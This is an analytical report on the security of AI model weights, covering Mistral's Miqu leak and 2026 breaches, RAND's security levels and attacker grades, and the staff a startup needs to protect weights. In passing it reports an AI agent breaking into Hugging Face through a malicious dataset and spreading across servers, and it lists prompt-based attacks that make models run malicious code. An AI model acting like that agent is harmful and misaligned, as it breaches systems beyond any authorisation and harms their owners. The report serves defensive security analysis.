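There is no evidence that the attackers took weights. Neither the seller nor Mistral mentioned any, and none of the 24 names suggests them. The claimed five gigabytes across 450 repositories is an average of 11 megabytes each, which is typical of code. Even a 4-bit copy of Mistral's 123-billion-weight model is 12 times the size of the whole archive. A compressed copy of the much smaller Mistral 7B would fit, but anyone can download that for free.

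This arithmetic covers only what the seller advertised. Stolen credentials might have opened other systems, and the evidence that they did not is Mistral's own statement about its research environments. The code could also help a later attacker, because it might reveal where Mistral keeps its weights and how it ships them. TechRadar reported that it allegedly included software for training models and delivering them to customers. The Mythos users similarly got in partly by using leaked knowledge of Anthropic's habits. That knowledge came from Mercor, which is itself on Mon Guide Finance's list of TeamPCP's victims.

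Police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August. Prosecutors allege that they were leading members of TeamPCP. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports that they face 14 charges in total. The charges against the younger man include dealing with criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. Neither the police nor the FBI mentioned Mistral in the statements The Record quoted.

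Australian investigators estimated that the group had compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed more than 500,000 credentials and stolen at least 300 gigabytes of data. A single 16-bit copy of Mistral's 123-billion-weight model takes up about 246 gigabytes. The group evidently collected passwords and code, and weights from large models cannot have made up much of the known total.

TeamPCP earned only a few tens of thousands of dollars, Google researcher Austin Larsen estimated, according to Mon Guide Finance. A $25,000 sale of Mistral's code would therefore have been one of its larger ones. Google knew the group well because an analyst from Mandiant, its security subsidiary, had been in TeamPCP's private chat since March.

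On 17 September, three weeks after the arrests, someone posted a new offer titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* for the French site Numerama. The denial is believable if the seller was reselling old code, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, thought the code looked a lot like what had been on sale in May. TeamPCP had shared its stolen data with other criminals in return for a cut of any ransom, so the seller could have been someone outside the group. If the code was genuine, the resemblance would support the claim that attackers stole repositories in May, which Mistral has never fully confirmed.

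### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are consistent with this, because the report treats leaks separately from theft, and in both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders. The Stable Diffusion leak is probably consistent with it too, although it is unclear how that file reached 4chan.

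The NovelAI break-in does seem to contradict Bengio and colleagues. Someone broke into the company, its weights spread online, and the company confirmed in a legal complaint that the files were its own. Bengio and colleagues include Midjourney, an image generator, in their list of ways to share models, so their claim about general-purpose models probably covers NovelAI's image generator too.

The statement is better defended as a claim about the most capable models, and read that way it holds up. Bengio and colleagues were discussing very expensive closed models, while NovelAI had adapted its generator from Stable Diffusion, which was free. Taken literally, the statement is too broad, because NovelAI, a small startup, is an exception. That exception is relevant to someone assessing startups, but not to a policymaker who wants to know whether a foreign government has copied a leading model.

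No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a finished model's weights in 2026 either. The break-in at Fireworks came closest. If the company or a customer confirmed that the intruders copied the incomplete weights, the break-in would be a second case of weight theft at a startup.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July could have been more serious, since many developers keep private models there. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. That doesn't rule out copying of private models, since copying a file doesn't change it. Hugging Face was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. OpenAI then announced that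 the agent had been running on one of its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Loose use of the word "theft" makes it harder to find cases of stolen weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, concerns companies that allegedly used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. This is distillation, and no weights were taken. The entry also covers Anthropic's accidental publication of 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, which did not include weights either.

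Another entry, OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, states as fact that 450 repositories were stolen. It adds that they contained training data, which goes beyond the seller's reported description and Mistral's statements. The OECD warns that these entries are not its official views. A researcher who counted incidents from such a database without checking them would include weight thefts that never happened.

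### Thefts that nobody sees

Unreported cases are a bigger problem than false ones. Public leaks get noticed, but a thief who wants to use a model privately has good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer may never notice, because it still has its own copy, and if it does notice, it may prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

If spies had stolen weights ten times, and each theft independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be about 60% (0.95^10). If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about one in 1,000. The absence of confirmed thefts is therefore reassuring only if thefts usually come to light. That may be true of thefts by amateurs, who tend to boast or post the files, but it is much less likely to be true of thefts by a competent intelligence agency.

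TeamPCP's campaign suggests that the public learns of only some break-ins, even when the criminals behind them draw attention to themselves. The group advertised what it had stolen on forums, Google had an analyst in the group's chat, and the police seized its devices. Google sent victims several hundred warnings, but Mon Guide Finance noted that many victims had never been publicly identified. Break-ins by an attacker that sold nothing and left no backups for investigators to find would have been even harder to count.

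The known incidents do not show that states have stolen many models. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could use Mythos, China must already have breached it. His worry is reasonable, given his 25 years in the industry, but he inferred the breach from how easily amateurs got in, not from any trace of a Chinese operation. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. That research is evidence that states could steal models, but incident counts provide almost no evidence of whether they have.

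### Large and small companies

Three of the four developers whose weights clearly got out were startups, but small developers far outnumber large ones, so the count alone does not show that startups are more careless. Meta and Mistral lost control of their weights after choosing to share copies, which a developer of any size can do. NovelAI is the only startup of the three that clearly lost finished weights to a break-in, and one case is too few to estimate how often this happens to startups.

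Large companies have their own disadvantages. They employ more people and contractors and attract more capable attackers. Journalists also watch them more closely, so their failures are more likely to be reported. Anthropic's size did not prevent the packaging error that exposed Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reported that GitHub removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations at Anthropic's request, but that one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, which kept a version online. Bengio and colleagues also mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

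The TanStack attack is a more direct comparison because the same worm hit Mistral and OpenAI in the same week. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the worm infected two employees' computers, reached some of the company's internal code repositories, and took a limited number of credentials but no other information or code. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm. The repositories had contained the certificates that prove its apps are genuine, so it replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update.

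OpenAI was better prepared because, after an earlier incident, it had begun installing settings that make computers wait before accepting newly published packages. Those settings would have blocked the malicious download, but the two infected computers did not have them yet.

By the companies' own accounts, OpenAI fared slightly better than Mistral. OpenAI published details of the intrusion into its repositories on 13 May and found no poisoned versions of its software. Mistral unknowingly distributed malicious code to its users, and it acknowledged the intrusion into its code system only in statements to the press. The difference may come from money and staff, or from which employees happened to install the package that day.

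GitHub's case suggests that size is even less of an advantage. Microsoft owns GitHub, and much of the world's software industry stores code there. In the same month, GitHub was investigating unauthorised access to its internal repositories after TeamPCP put them up for sale (The Hacker News, 2026).

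## What the proposed security levels require

Outsiders learn of few quiet thefts, so the best evidence about the attackers behind them is the judgement of people who have worked against such attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) collects these judgements and uses them to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

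The introduction to RAND's report mentions "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and a footnote cites press reports on Miqu and Meta's LLaMA. Neither leak is among the hundreds of real attacks the report describes later.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The paper is based on interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The paper also draws on academic papers, commercial security reports and press coverage.

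*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, in nine categories, that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. The researchers included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. They also included new methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and secret ones that several experts testified to.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
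|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption that protects a login |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes a model run malicious code |
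| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a machine |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected memory stick in a car park |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with a package that the company's programmers use |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The worm that reached Mistral in May 2026 is a typical supply-chain attack. Another method uses a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip, which can give an attacker remote control of a computer. Networks holding government secrets are supposed to have no outside connection, but one expert consulted for the paper said they make unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year.

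### Five grades of attacker

RAND graded attackers by the resources behind a single operation, and called the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5.

| Grade | Typical attacker | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited skills | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
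| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or one person with inside access | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

RAND gave insiders and criminal gangs the same grade because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

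The experts then helped estimate how feasible each vector was for each grade, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribing or persuading an employee scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Placing a trained candidate in a job at the company scored 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5.

These scores represent the chance that one operation makes useful progress against an average technology company with basic security, not the chance that it gets the weights. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. A method with a 10% chance of working would score 1, but ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

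### What expert judgement can establish

The list of vectors is the strongest part of the study because most entries rest on recorded attacks. The scores are less well supported, since they are rough averages of expert answers and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. After the first round, experts saw the tentative scores and were encouraged to concentrate on those they disputed. This saved time, but someone without a firm view would probably have left the existing number alone, so the scores may overstate how much the experts agreed.

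Opinions were closest on ordinary hacking and on attackers up to OC3. They varied widely on supply chains, physical break-ins, human spying and what states can do. RAND's figures for the gap between states and other attackers are slightly inconsistent. The main text lists eight vectors that only OC4 and OC5 can use, while a summary figure shows about a dozen.

RAND thinks its estimates may be too low for the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a good reason to consult such people, but outsiders cannot check what they say, and people who spend their careers on state espionage may overestimate the threat.

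Expert judgement can establish that a method exists and roughly who can use it, but it provides little evidence of how often anyone tries it on an AI company. RAND also did not test whether a company that adopted all the measures at one level would keep out the attacker that level is meant to stop. The experts may also have had large companies in mind. RAND did not list startups, or customers that run models on their own machines, as separate groups among its interviewees.

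The authors generally placed each measure at the lowest level where the matching attacker scored above 1 for the attack that measure counters, then adjusted the placements with the experts. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

### SL1 and SL2

SL1 should stop amateurs (OC1). The company encrypts its weights, keeps them mainly in a commercial cloud, limits access to relevant groups of employees and logs that access. Staff log in with a password and a second check, such as a code from a phone, and get basic training when they join. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products, since home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

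SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets (OC2). Weights may be stored only on servers, never on laptops, and security staff must either prevent unauthorised copies or regularly search the network for them. The whole relevant development team can have access, but each member must confirm their identity with a physical security key. An accredited outside firm must try to break in before the company considers the system secure. Guards must control entry to the data centre, and renting space from a standard cloud company meets this requirement.

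SL2 sets no limit on how much data an authorised person can take out of the network. RAND deliberately left insiders out of this level's threat model but warned that they are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

The experts largely agreed on both levels, which consist of established security practices. A startup could adopt most of these practices now, although round-the-clock cover and outside testing cost money.

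### SL3

SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3). Its most important rule is that nobody, including authorised staff, may read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways to let people work without that access:

- They can use software that the security team has checked, for example a program that accepts text and returns only the model's answer.
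- They can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, if the server strictly limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely with the weights in a room whose computers have no outside connection, and which nobody may enter or leave with a storage device.

Only 100 people may run code under the output limit, 50 may use the isolated room and 20 may copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. No outside service may access the weights.

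Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, explained the reason for such limits in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is only about 36% (0.98^50). Nevo chose 98% as an illustration, and at 99.9% the chance would be about 95%. Few managers could say which figure applies to their own staff, and the chance of avoiding a leak falls further with every customer whose employees can also read the file.

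Output limits work better for large models than for small ones. RAND's example limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model but about 14% of the smallest Miqu file, which people found good enough to use. To stay under RAND's suggested ceiling of 1% a year, the developer of a model like Miqu would have to limit output to about 29 kilobytes an hour across all its researchers, roughly ten pages of plain text. RAND concedes that output limits may stop being workable if small models become dangerous. A startup with small models would therefore have to rely mostly on checked software or an isolated room.

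SL3 is also the first level to require substantial staff vetting. The company must run background checks on all employees and screen those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It must keep the weights on machines that no other organisation shares, and guard or lock its data centres at all times. It must also have two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

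These measures require no new technology, but many of them change how researchers work. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for finding faults in models or studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, and so break the proposed rules. The experts accepted the outline of SL3 but disagreed about details, especially how many people should have access. Some thought weights could never be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

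### SL4 and SL5

SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state agencies (OC4). Weights stay in physically separate setups, and hardware limits each setup's total output to a small share of the model's size, such as 5% a year. Requests pass through simple, specialised chips that cannot run other programs. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot approve a malicious change overnight.

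People with direct access are vetted in a similar way to American staff who handle nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors, bans phones near the machines, gives its security team a veto over business decisions and maintains four independent layers of defence.

Some of the measures SL4 requires were not available when RAND wrote its report. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet the storage rules. It also found large gaps in the auditing of network cards and AI chips, and judged that confidential computing on AI chips was not yet ready for commercial use.

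SL5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). It requires companies to train models on a network with no outside connection, under armed guard, and nobody may work on the system alone. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month. Each of the three Miqu files was smaller than that, but RAND would also require several people to approve every transfer and each storage device to hold less than a hundredth of the full weights. For models in use, RAND proposes sealed devices that can run or fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights, though it knew of no existing device of this kind.

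RAND said SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the work, such as rebuilding data centres, could take years. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but a company that needs to climb several levels quickly should start the slow work early.

The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better understood as informed proposals than as settled requirements.

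### Miqu against the levels

Mistral lawfully gave a customer a copy of the model, the customer held it outside Mistral's network, and one of the customer's employees uploaded it. SL1 would not have prevented this. If the customer had kept a log, it might have shown who uploaded the copy, but only afterwards.

SL2 comes closer to preventing a leak like Miqu. RAND wrote its rule that weights must not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system" for the developer's own network, though the wording also seems to forbid sending a customer an ordinary file. Even if the customer had followed the rule too, and kept the model on a well-run server with encryption and security keys, an employee with permission to read the weights could still have copied them.

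SL3 is the first level that would have blocked the leak, because it would have kept Mistral from handing over a file to run as the customer wished. The rule against reading the weights directly covers every copy, and approved copies must stay inside the developer's access-control system. Mistral might have tried to supply the model behind vetted software instead, but the customer's administrators would have controlled the computer and could probably have bypassed the software.

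SL4 explicitly forbids any third party from having access to the weights. At SL5, RAND again allows copies on customers' premises, but only inside sealed devices. The customer would own a device that runs the model but would have no way to extract the weights. Such devices would have stopped the employee who leaked Miqu and still let Mistral make the sale, but no one was making them at the time.

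RAND says little about protecting copies held by customers. It lists on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model independently, as one of five settings in which models need protection, but its only specific proposal for that setting is the sealed device. It gives developers no advice on vetting a customer's staff, inspecting its servers or deciding which customers should get a copy.

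The threat analysis has the same gap. None of the 38 attack vectors covers a customer's employee publishing a copy that the customer lawfully held. The closest vector involves less secure extra copies, and RAND's examples are backups and stolen laptops. RAND's attacker grades also fit the case poorly. The Miqu employee needed no more money or skill than an amateur but had an insider's access, and the insiders RAND considers work for the developer.

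RAND might not have expected Mistral to protect Miqu at SL3. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and Miqu was a four-month-old derivative of a model that Meta had published.

### Newer proposals

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into instructions. The first draft, dated March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose technical members include security engineers from frontier AI companies. The goal is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

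Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections. Inside it, even more isolated zones called weight enclaves hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeated every other defence would still need an impractically long time to extract a model. Like RAND's output limits, this assumes that the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave the enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

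The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with continuous walls, double-door entrances and shielding against stray radio signals. Staff fall into five tiers. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Companies would rescreen them every 13 months, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can match the threat and suggest companies may need government help.

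The chips are not ready either. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, some protections still depend on the host computer's main processor, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. Companies that want better protection have to ask for it while manufacturers are still designing a chip. The draft makes SL5 more concrete but does not show that anyone can reach it. It lists several basic questions as open, including whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its buildings, as the draft now allows.

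The draft is also less useful than RAND's version to a company that sells its models. It covers developing, training and using models internally, on a network that customers cannot reach. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model than from selling access to it. A startup that depends on customers could not run its main product on such a network, let alone send customers the weights.

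RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends its scheme from weights to the techniques that make models better or cheaper, and defines five parallel levels for protecting them. It identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. It mainly recommends dividing up knowledge so that few people and few computers hold a complete technique.

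Techniques are harder to contain than weights because they can leak through a few lines of code or a conversation. The study's participants rated obtaining techniques through people as highly feasible even for amateurs, whereas in 2024 RAND's experts gave amateurs the lowest score for bribing or extorting staff to reach weights. These results are compatible because someone can accidentally reveal an idea while talking at a conference, but could not convey a model's 70 billion weights that way.

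The code that attackers reached at Mistral in May 2026 may have contained such techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each company to decide which techniques deserve protection. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its techniques. They think frontier developers can probably start on the first three levels now, while the top two may require government support and years of preparation.

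### Where the leading companies stood

Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun work on SL4, and that some were much lower.

Thiergart said this was a personal estimate that was not publicly stated anywhere. It deserves some weight because running the task force involves regular contact with the companies' security staff, but Thiergart's talk included no company names or measurements. According to the talk, researchers at some AI companies still kept weights on their laptops. SL2 forbids this, so the estimate looks generous.

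The estimate is a year and a half old, and companies may have improved since. It also covers only frontier companies, so it is not direct evidence about startups. But if the largest developers had not finished SL3 by mid-2025, Mistral probably had not done so by January 2024, when it was less than a year old.

### Stronger methods in weaker hands

AI-assisted attacks became more common in 2026. RAND grades attackers by their resources, so if one person with AI tools can do what once took ten professionals several months, that person now counts as an OC3 attacker. The definition of OC3 has not changed, but many more people meet it, and a company that chose SL2 because it expected only opportunists may need SL3.

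Unknown software flaws show how this could happen. RAND reported that they sold for $10,000 to $2.5 million each, so an OC2 attacker's entire budget would barely have bought the cheapest. Thiergart noted in the 2025 talk that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in the Linux kernel. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and the AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, both in 2026, also suggest that this could happen.

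These cases show that AI can do some of the work of a skilled intruder, but not how much each grade has changed. RAND has not published new scores for the attack vectors against weights. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, although a startup with few security staff may be slower to install the fixes.

Some of RAND's measures should hold up better than others against an attacker who has many flaws unknown to the defender. Such an attacker can break through several layers of software, so RAND asks for four independent layers at SL4 instead of two. A hardware limit on output and a rule that nobody may read the weights work the same way however clever the intruder is. These flaws barely affect the risk of a leak like Miqu, because the employee did not need to exploit any.

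### Startups and open research

Critics can object that RAND designed the levels for large companies with secrets to keep, and that they don't suit startups or researchers who share their work. Much of this is fair. SL3 requires at least two dozen security staff, which is more people than some startups employ. Its ban on reading weights would stop a lot of ordinary research. The limit of 50 people in the isolated room would exclude few people at a company with 60 employees.

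RAND intended its security levels to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them, and describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wanted to create a shared understanding of how particular measures translate into actual security. RAND wrote the 2024 report for frontier companies and the policymakers who deal with them, and it sees no value in securing copies of a model that the developer has already published. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the report's purpose in the same terms and call their own scheme "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

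This answers the objection for open research, which the levels were never meant to cover, but only partly for startups. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, and a spy agency that wants a model will not send a weaker team because the developer is small. A startup that trained a dangerous model would need the same protection as a large company and would have fewer people to provide it.

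A startup can apply the levels to each model separately. Mistral, for example, could have accepted SL2 for the old model it gave to a few customers and aimed for SL3 for its best model, as long as it gave no customer the best model's weights. The levels help with this choice because they show which attackers the company would not be protected against. A law or contract that required one level for all of a developer's models would remove that choice, and RAND did not design the levels for that use.

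## Staff and money needed for weight security

Mistral had about 25 employees when Miqu leaked. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) calls for at least two dozen security staff, so Mistral would have had to nearly double in size to meet it. By 2026 the company employed around 1,000 people, and a security team of 24 would have been about 2% of its staff. Headcount limited how well Mistral could protect its weights in early 2024, at least above SL2. Lack of money is a weaker explanation, because the company had raised €385 million the month before the leak.

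### Mistral's growth

Mistral made its first hire on 5 June 2023 and its 100th on 30 September 2024, according to its company page, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*. Between those dates, about a month after the leak, The Economist's *Meet the French start up hoping to take on OpenAI* put the staff at 25. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, reported 200 employees, 60 of them researchers. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026) reports that Mistral gave its headcount as 1,000 in May 2026, and that Mensch recalled it had 15 people when it began working with its first customer.

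| Date | Employees | 24 security staff as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first customer | 15 | 160% |
| Late February 2024 | 25 | 96% |
| End of September 2024 | 100 | 24% |
| March 2025 | 200 | 12% |
| May 2026 | 1,000 | 2.4% |

Other headcount figures differ somewhat. *How many employees work at Mistral AI?*, from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates 1,019 for March 2026, which fits, but 95 for 2023, which is hard to reconcile with 25 in February 2024. In June 2026, Mistral AI's careers page still listed only "800+" team members, perhaps because nobody had updated it.

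Growth this fast also causes a security problem. If Mistral had 200 employees in March 2025 and 1,000 in May 2026, at least 80% of its staff had been there for 14 months or less. The company had to vet each new employee, give them accounts and decide what they could see, and the people making those decisions were often new too.

### Security jobs

Mistral does not appear to publish the size of its security team, so job adverts are the nearest substitute. Mistral AI's *Software Engineer, Security*, which is undated, seems to be the earliest. The engineer would spend 80% of the time on ordinary software work, such as launching new models, leaving at most eight hours of a 40-hour week for security. The engineer would report to the head of engineering.

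In about April 2025, Mistral AI advertised for an Information & Security Officer to work on certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and on the software that runs its programs across many servers. It also sought a contractor for the same role in a listing titled *Freelance Information & Security Officer*, which came down that June. Mistral then had at least 200 employees. It may already have had other security staff, so these adverts do not show when it hired its first security specialist.

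Hiring picked up that winter. Between December 2025 and September 2026 Mistral advertised at least nine security posts:

- two in compliance, beginning with *Security Compliance, Lead* (2025)
- a team lead for infrastructure and applications, who would report to a chief information security officer, in *CyberSecurity Team Lead, Infrastructure and Application*
- an engineer for the system that collects security alerts, in *Cybersecurity Engineer, SIEM* (2026)
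- an engineer to build security into software development, in *CyberSecurity Engineer, DevSecOps* (2026)
- an engineer to attack the company's own systems, in *CyberSecurity, Offensive Security Engineer* (2026)
- an analyst to watch for intrusions, in *CyberSecurity Engineer, SOC Analyst*
- a leader for responding to break-ins, in *CyberSecurity Engineer, Incident Response Lead* (2026)
- a platform engineer, in *CyberSecurity, Platform Security Engineer*

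At least five of the nine predate the TanStack attack in May 2026, so that attack cannot explain the whole expansion.

Some of the job descriptions suggest that Mistral's security work was unfinished. The analyst's duties include collecting security logs from every Mistral environment in one place, which suggests that some were not there yet. Mistral advertised for the incident response lead on 22 June, six weeks after the attack. That person would help define how the company investigates break-ins and might later build a dedicated team, so Mistral probably did not have such a team yet.

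Job adverts are a poor way to count security staff. A company with a full security team has no security jobs to advertise, and one advert can lead to several hires or none. The websites that collect adverts are also unreliable. One lists Mistral as having five employees, and another describes the company as a French restaurant in Boston.

In September 2026 *Careers at Mistral AI*, a job board run by the Mistral investor a16z, listed 190 openings. Of the 25 newest, one was in security (a compliance engineer) and three were in recruitment. These 25 are not a random sample, and even if they were, the full list could include anywhere from almost no security posts to about 39.

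The larger gap is the lack of matching staff counts from other startups and from a large developer such as OpenAI or Google. Without them, nobody can say whether Mistral's security team is small for a company of its size. There also appears to be no good survey of when AI startups hire their first security specialist or what share of their budgets goes to security.

Figures for ordinary software companies would not fill that gap, because AI developers spend so much on processors. Suppose a startup spends €5 million of its €50 million budget on security, or 10%. If it then spends another €50 million renting processors, the share falls to 5%, although its protection has not changed.

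### The cost of watching at all hours

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. If holidays, training and illness take up nine weeks a year, each employee works 43 weeks, or 1,720 hours. Covering all 8,760 hours in a year then takes 5.1 people, or 5.8 at France's standard 35-hour week.

Those five or six people are only enough to keep one person on duty at a time. If that person starts investigating an alert at 3 a.m., nobody is watching for the next one until a colleague wakes up and logs in.

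A single specialist who works office hours leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours uncovered. An insider who started an hour-long upload like Miqu's on a Friday night would finish long before the specialist returned on Monday morning.

The table compares three imaginary companies. Its last row assumes that every employee can read the weights and that each has a 99.9% chance of never leaking them.

| | 30 employees | 300 employees | 3,000 employees |
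|---|---|---|---|
| Six people for one round-the-clock post | 20% of staff | 2% | 0.2% |
| Background checks on all staff | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Chance that nobody leaks | 97% | 74% | 5% |

Few companies with 30 employees would assign six of them to security monitoring. A company that size can instead pay an outside firm whose analysts monitor many clients at once, or have software send alerts to an engineer's phone. Both options cost much less, but an outside analyst may not know which large transfers are normal for an AI developer. Alerts help only if the software receives the relevant logs and someone has written a rule for the right event.

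### Costs that depend on size

Monitoring is the clearest fixed cost. Testing by an outside firm is another, since its price depends mostly on how many systems the testers must examine. Building software that lets researchers use a model without reading its weights is also a fixed cost. A company of 30 needs nearly as much engineering for it as a company of 3,000 but has fewer engineers to spare.

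The total cost of vetting, training, laptops and security keys rises with the number of employees. These expenses take up a similar share of small and large budgets, so they put startups at little disadvantage, although a large company may get a discount.

Restricting access is often easier in a small company. SL3's limit on the isolated room, for example, might force a large company to exclude hundreds of researchers. But the advantage depends on how many people have access to the weights, not on how many the company employs. If the company of 3,000 let only 30 people read the weights, its chance of avoiding a leak would also be 97%. If the company of 30 sent copies to five customers and 20 people at each could read them, its chance would drop to about 88%.

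### Small teams

Startups have fewer old systems to protect, such as servers set up years ago and forgotten. This advantage shrinks as a company grows, particularly if it buys others. According to VentureBeat, Mistral acquired Koyeb, a cloud software company, in February 2026 and Emmi AI, which makes physics models, that May. Each acquisition brings in accounts, code and computers that another team set up.

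In a company of 25, colleagues know one another and might notice odd behaviour, but they may be slow to suspect a friend and have little time to watch one another. Mensch told Gil that Mistral looked for scientists who could do everything from infrastructure to mathematics. Hiring this way helps a company build a model quickly, but people who do every job tend to need access to every system. Many security rules assume that different people do different jobs, for instance that one person writes a change to sensitive code and another approves it.

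Small companies rely heavily on outside software because they cannot write everything themselves. Large companies use the same free packages, as OpenAI's experience in May 2026 shows, but they have more people to check updates and fix any problems they cause.

A startup's early customers also have more bargaining power. A month after the leak, The Economist noted that Mistral had "yet to generate meaningful revenues". A supplier in that position can hardly insist on inspecting a large client's servers or vetting its administrators. If the client wants a copy of the weights, refusing may lose the company one of its few sources of income. Hiring more security staff would not help much with this, although it might give the startup someone responsible for objecting to such requests.

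### What renting leaves open

Cloud companies can take over much of the fixed cost. They guard buildings, repair hardware, update the software that their customers' programs run on and keep staff on duty all night, and they spread the expense over thousands of customers. A startup with 25 employees can have all this on its first day. For physical security up to SL2, renting servers is probably its best option.

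The cloud company protects its own systems, however, and normally leaves its customers to decide who may log in and what they may do. Several of the attack vectors that RAND lists therefore remain open:

- **Stolen credentials.** A thief with an employee's access key looks like the employee. The program hidden in Mistral's Python package in May 2026 searched for keys of this kind.
- **Wrong settings.** A startup can give too many people access to a storage folder, or make it public by mistake.
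- **Extra copies.** The cloud company cannot protect weights that a researcher has downloaded to a laptop.
- **Poisoned packages.** Malicious code that the startup installs on a rented server runs there as it would anywhere else.
- **Approved access.** Contractors, suppliers and customers can misuse access that the startup gave them.

Renting also adds a supplier that someone can attack. In October 2026, an intruder got into Fireworks through its cloud provider. A well-run cloud company may still be much harder to break into than a startup's own server room, but RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not protect a company against the others.

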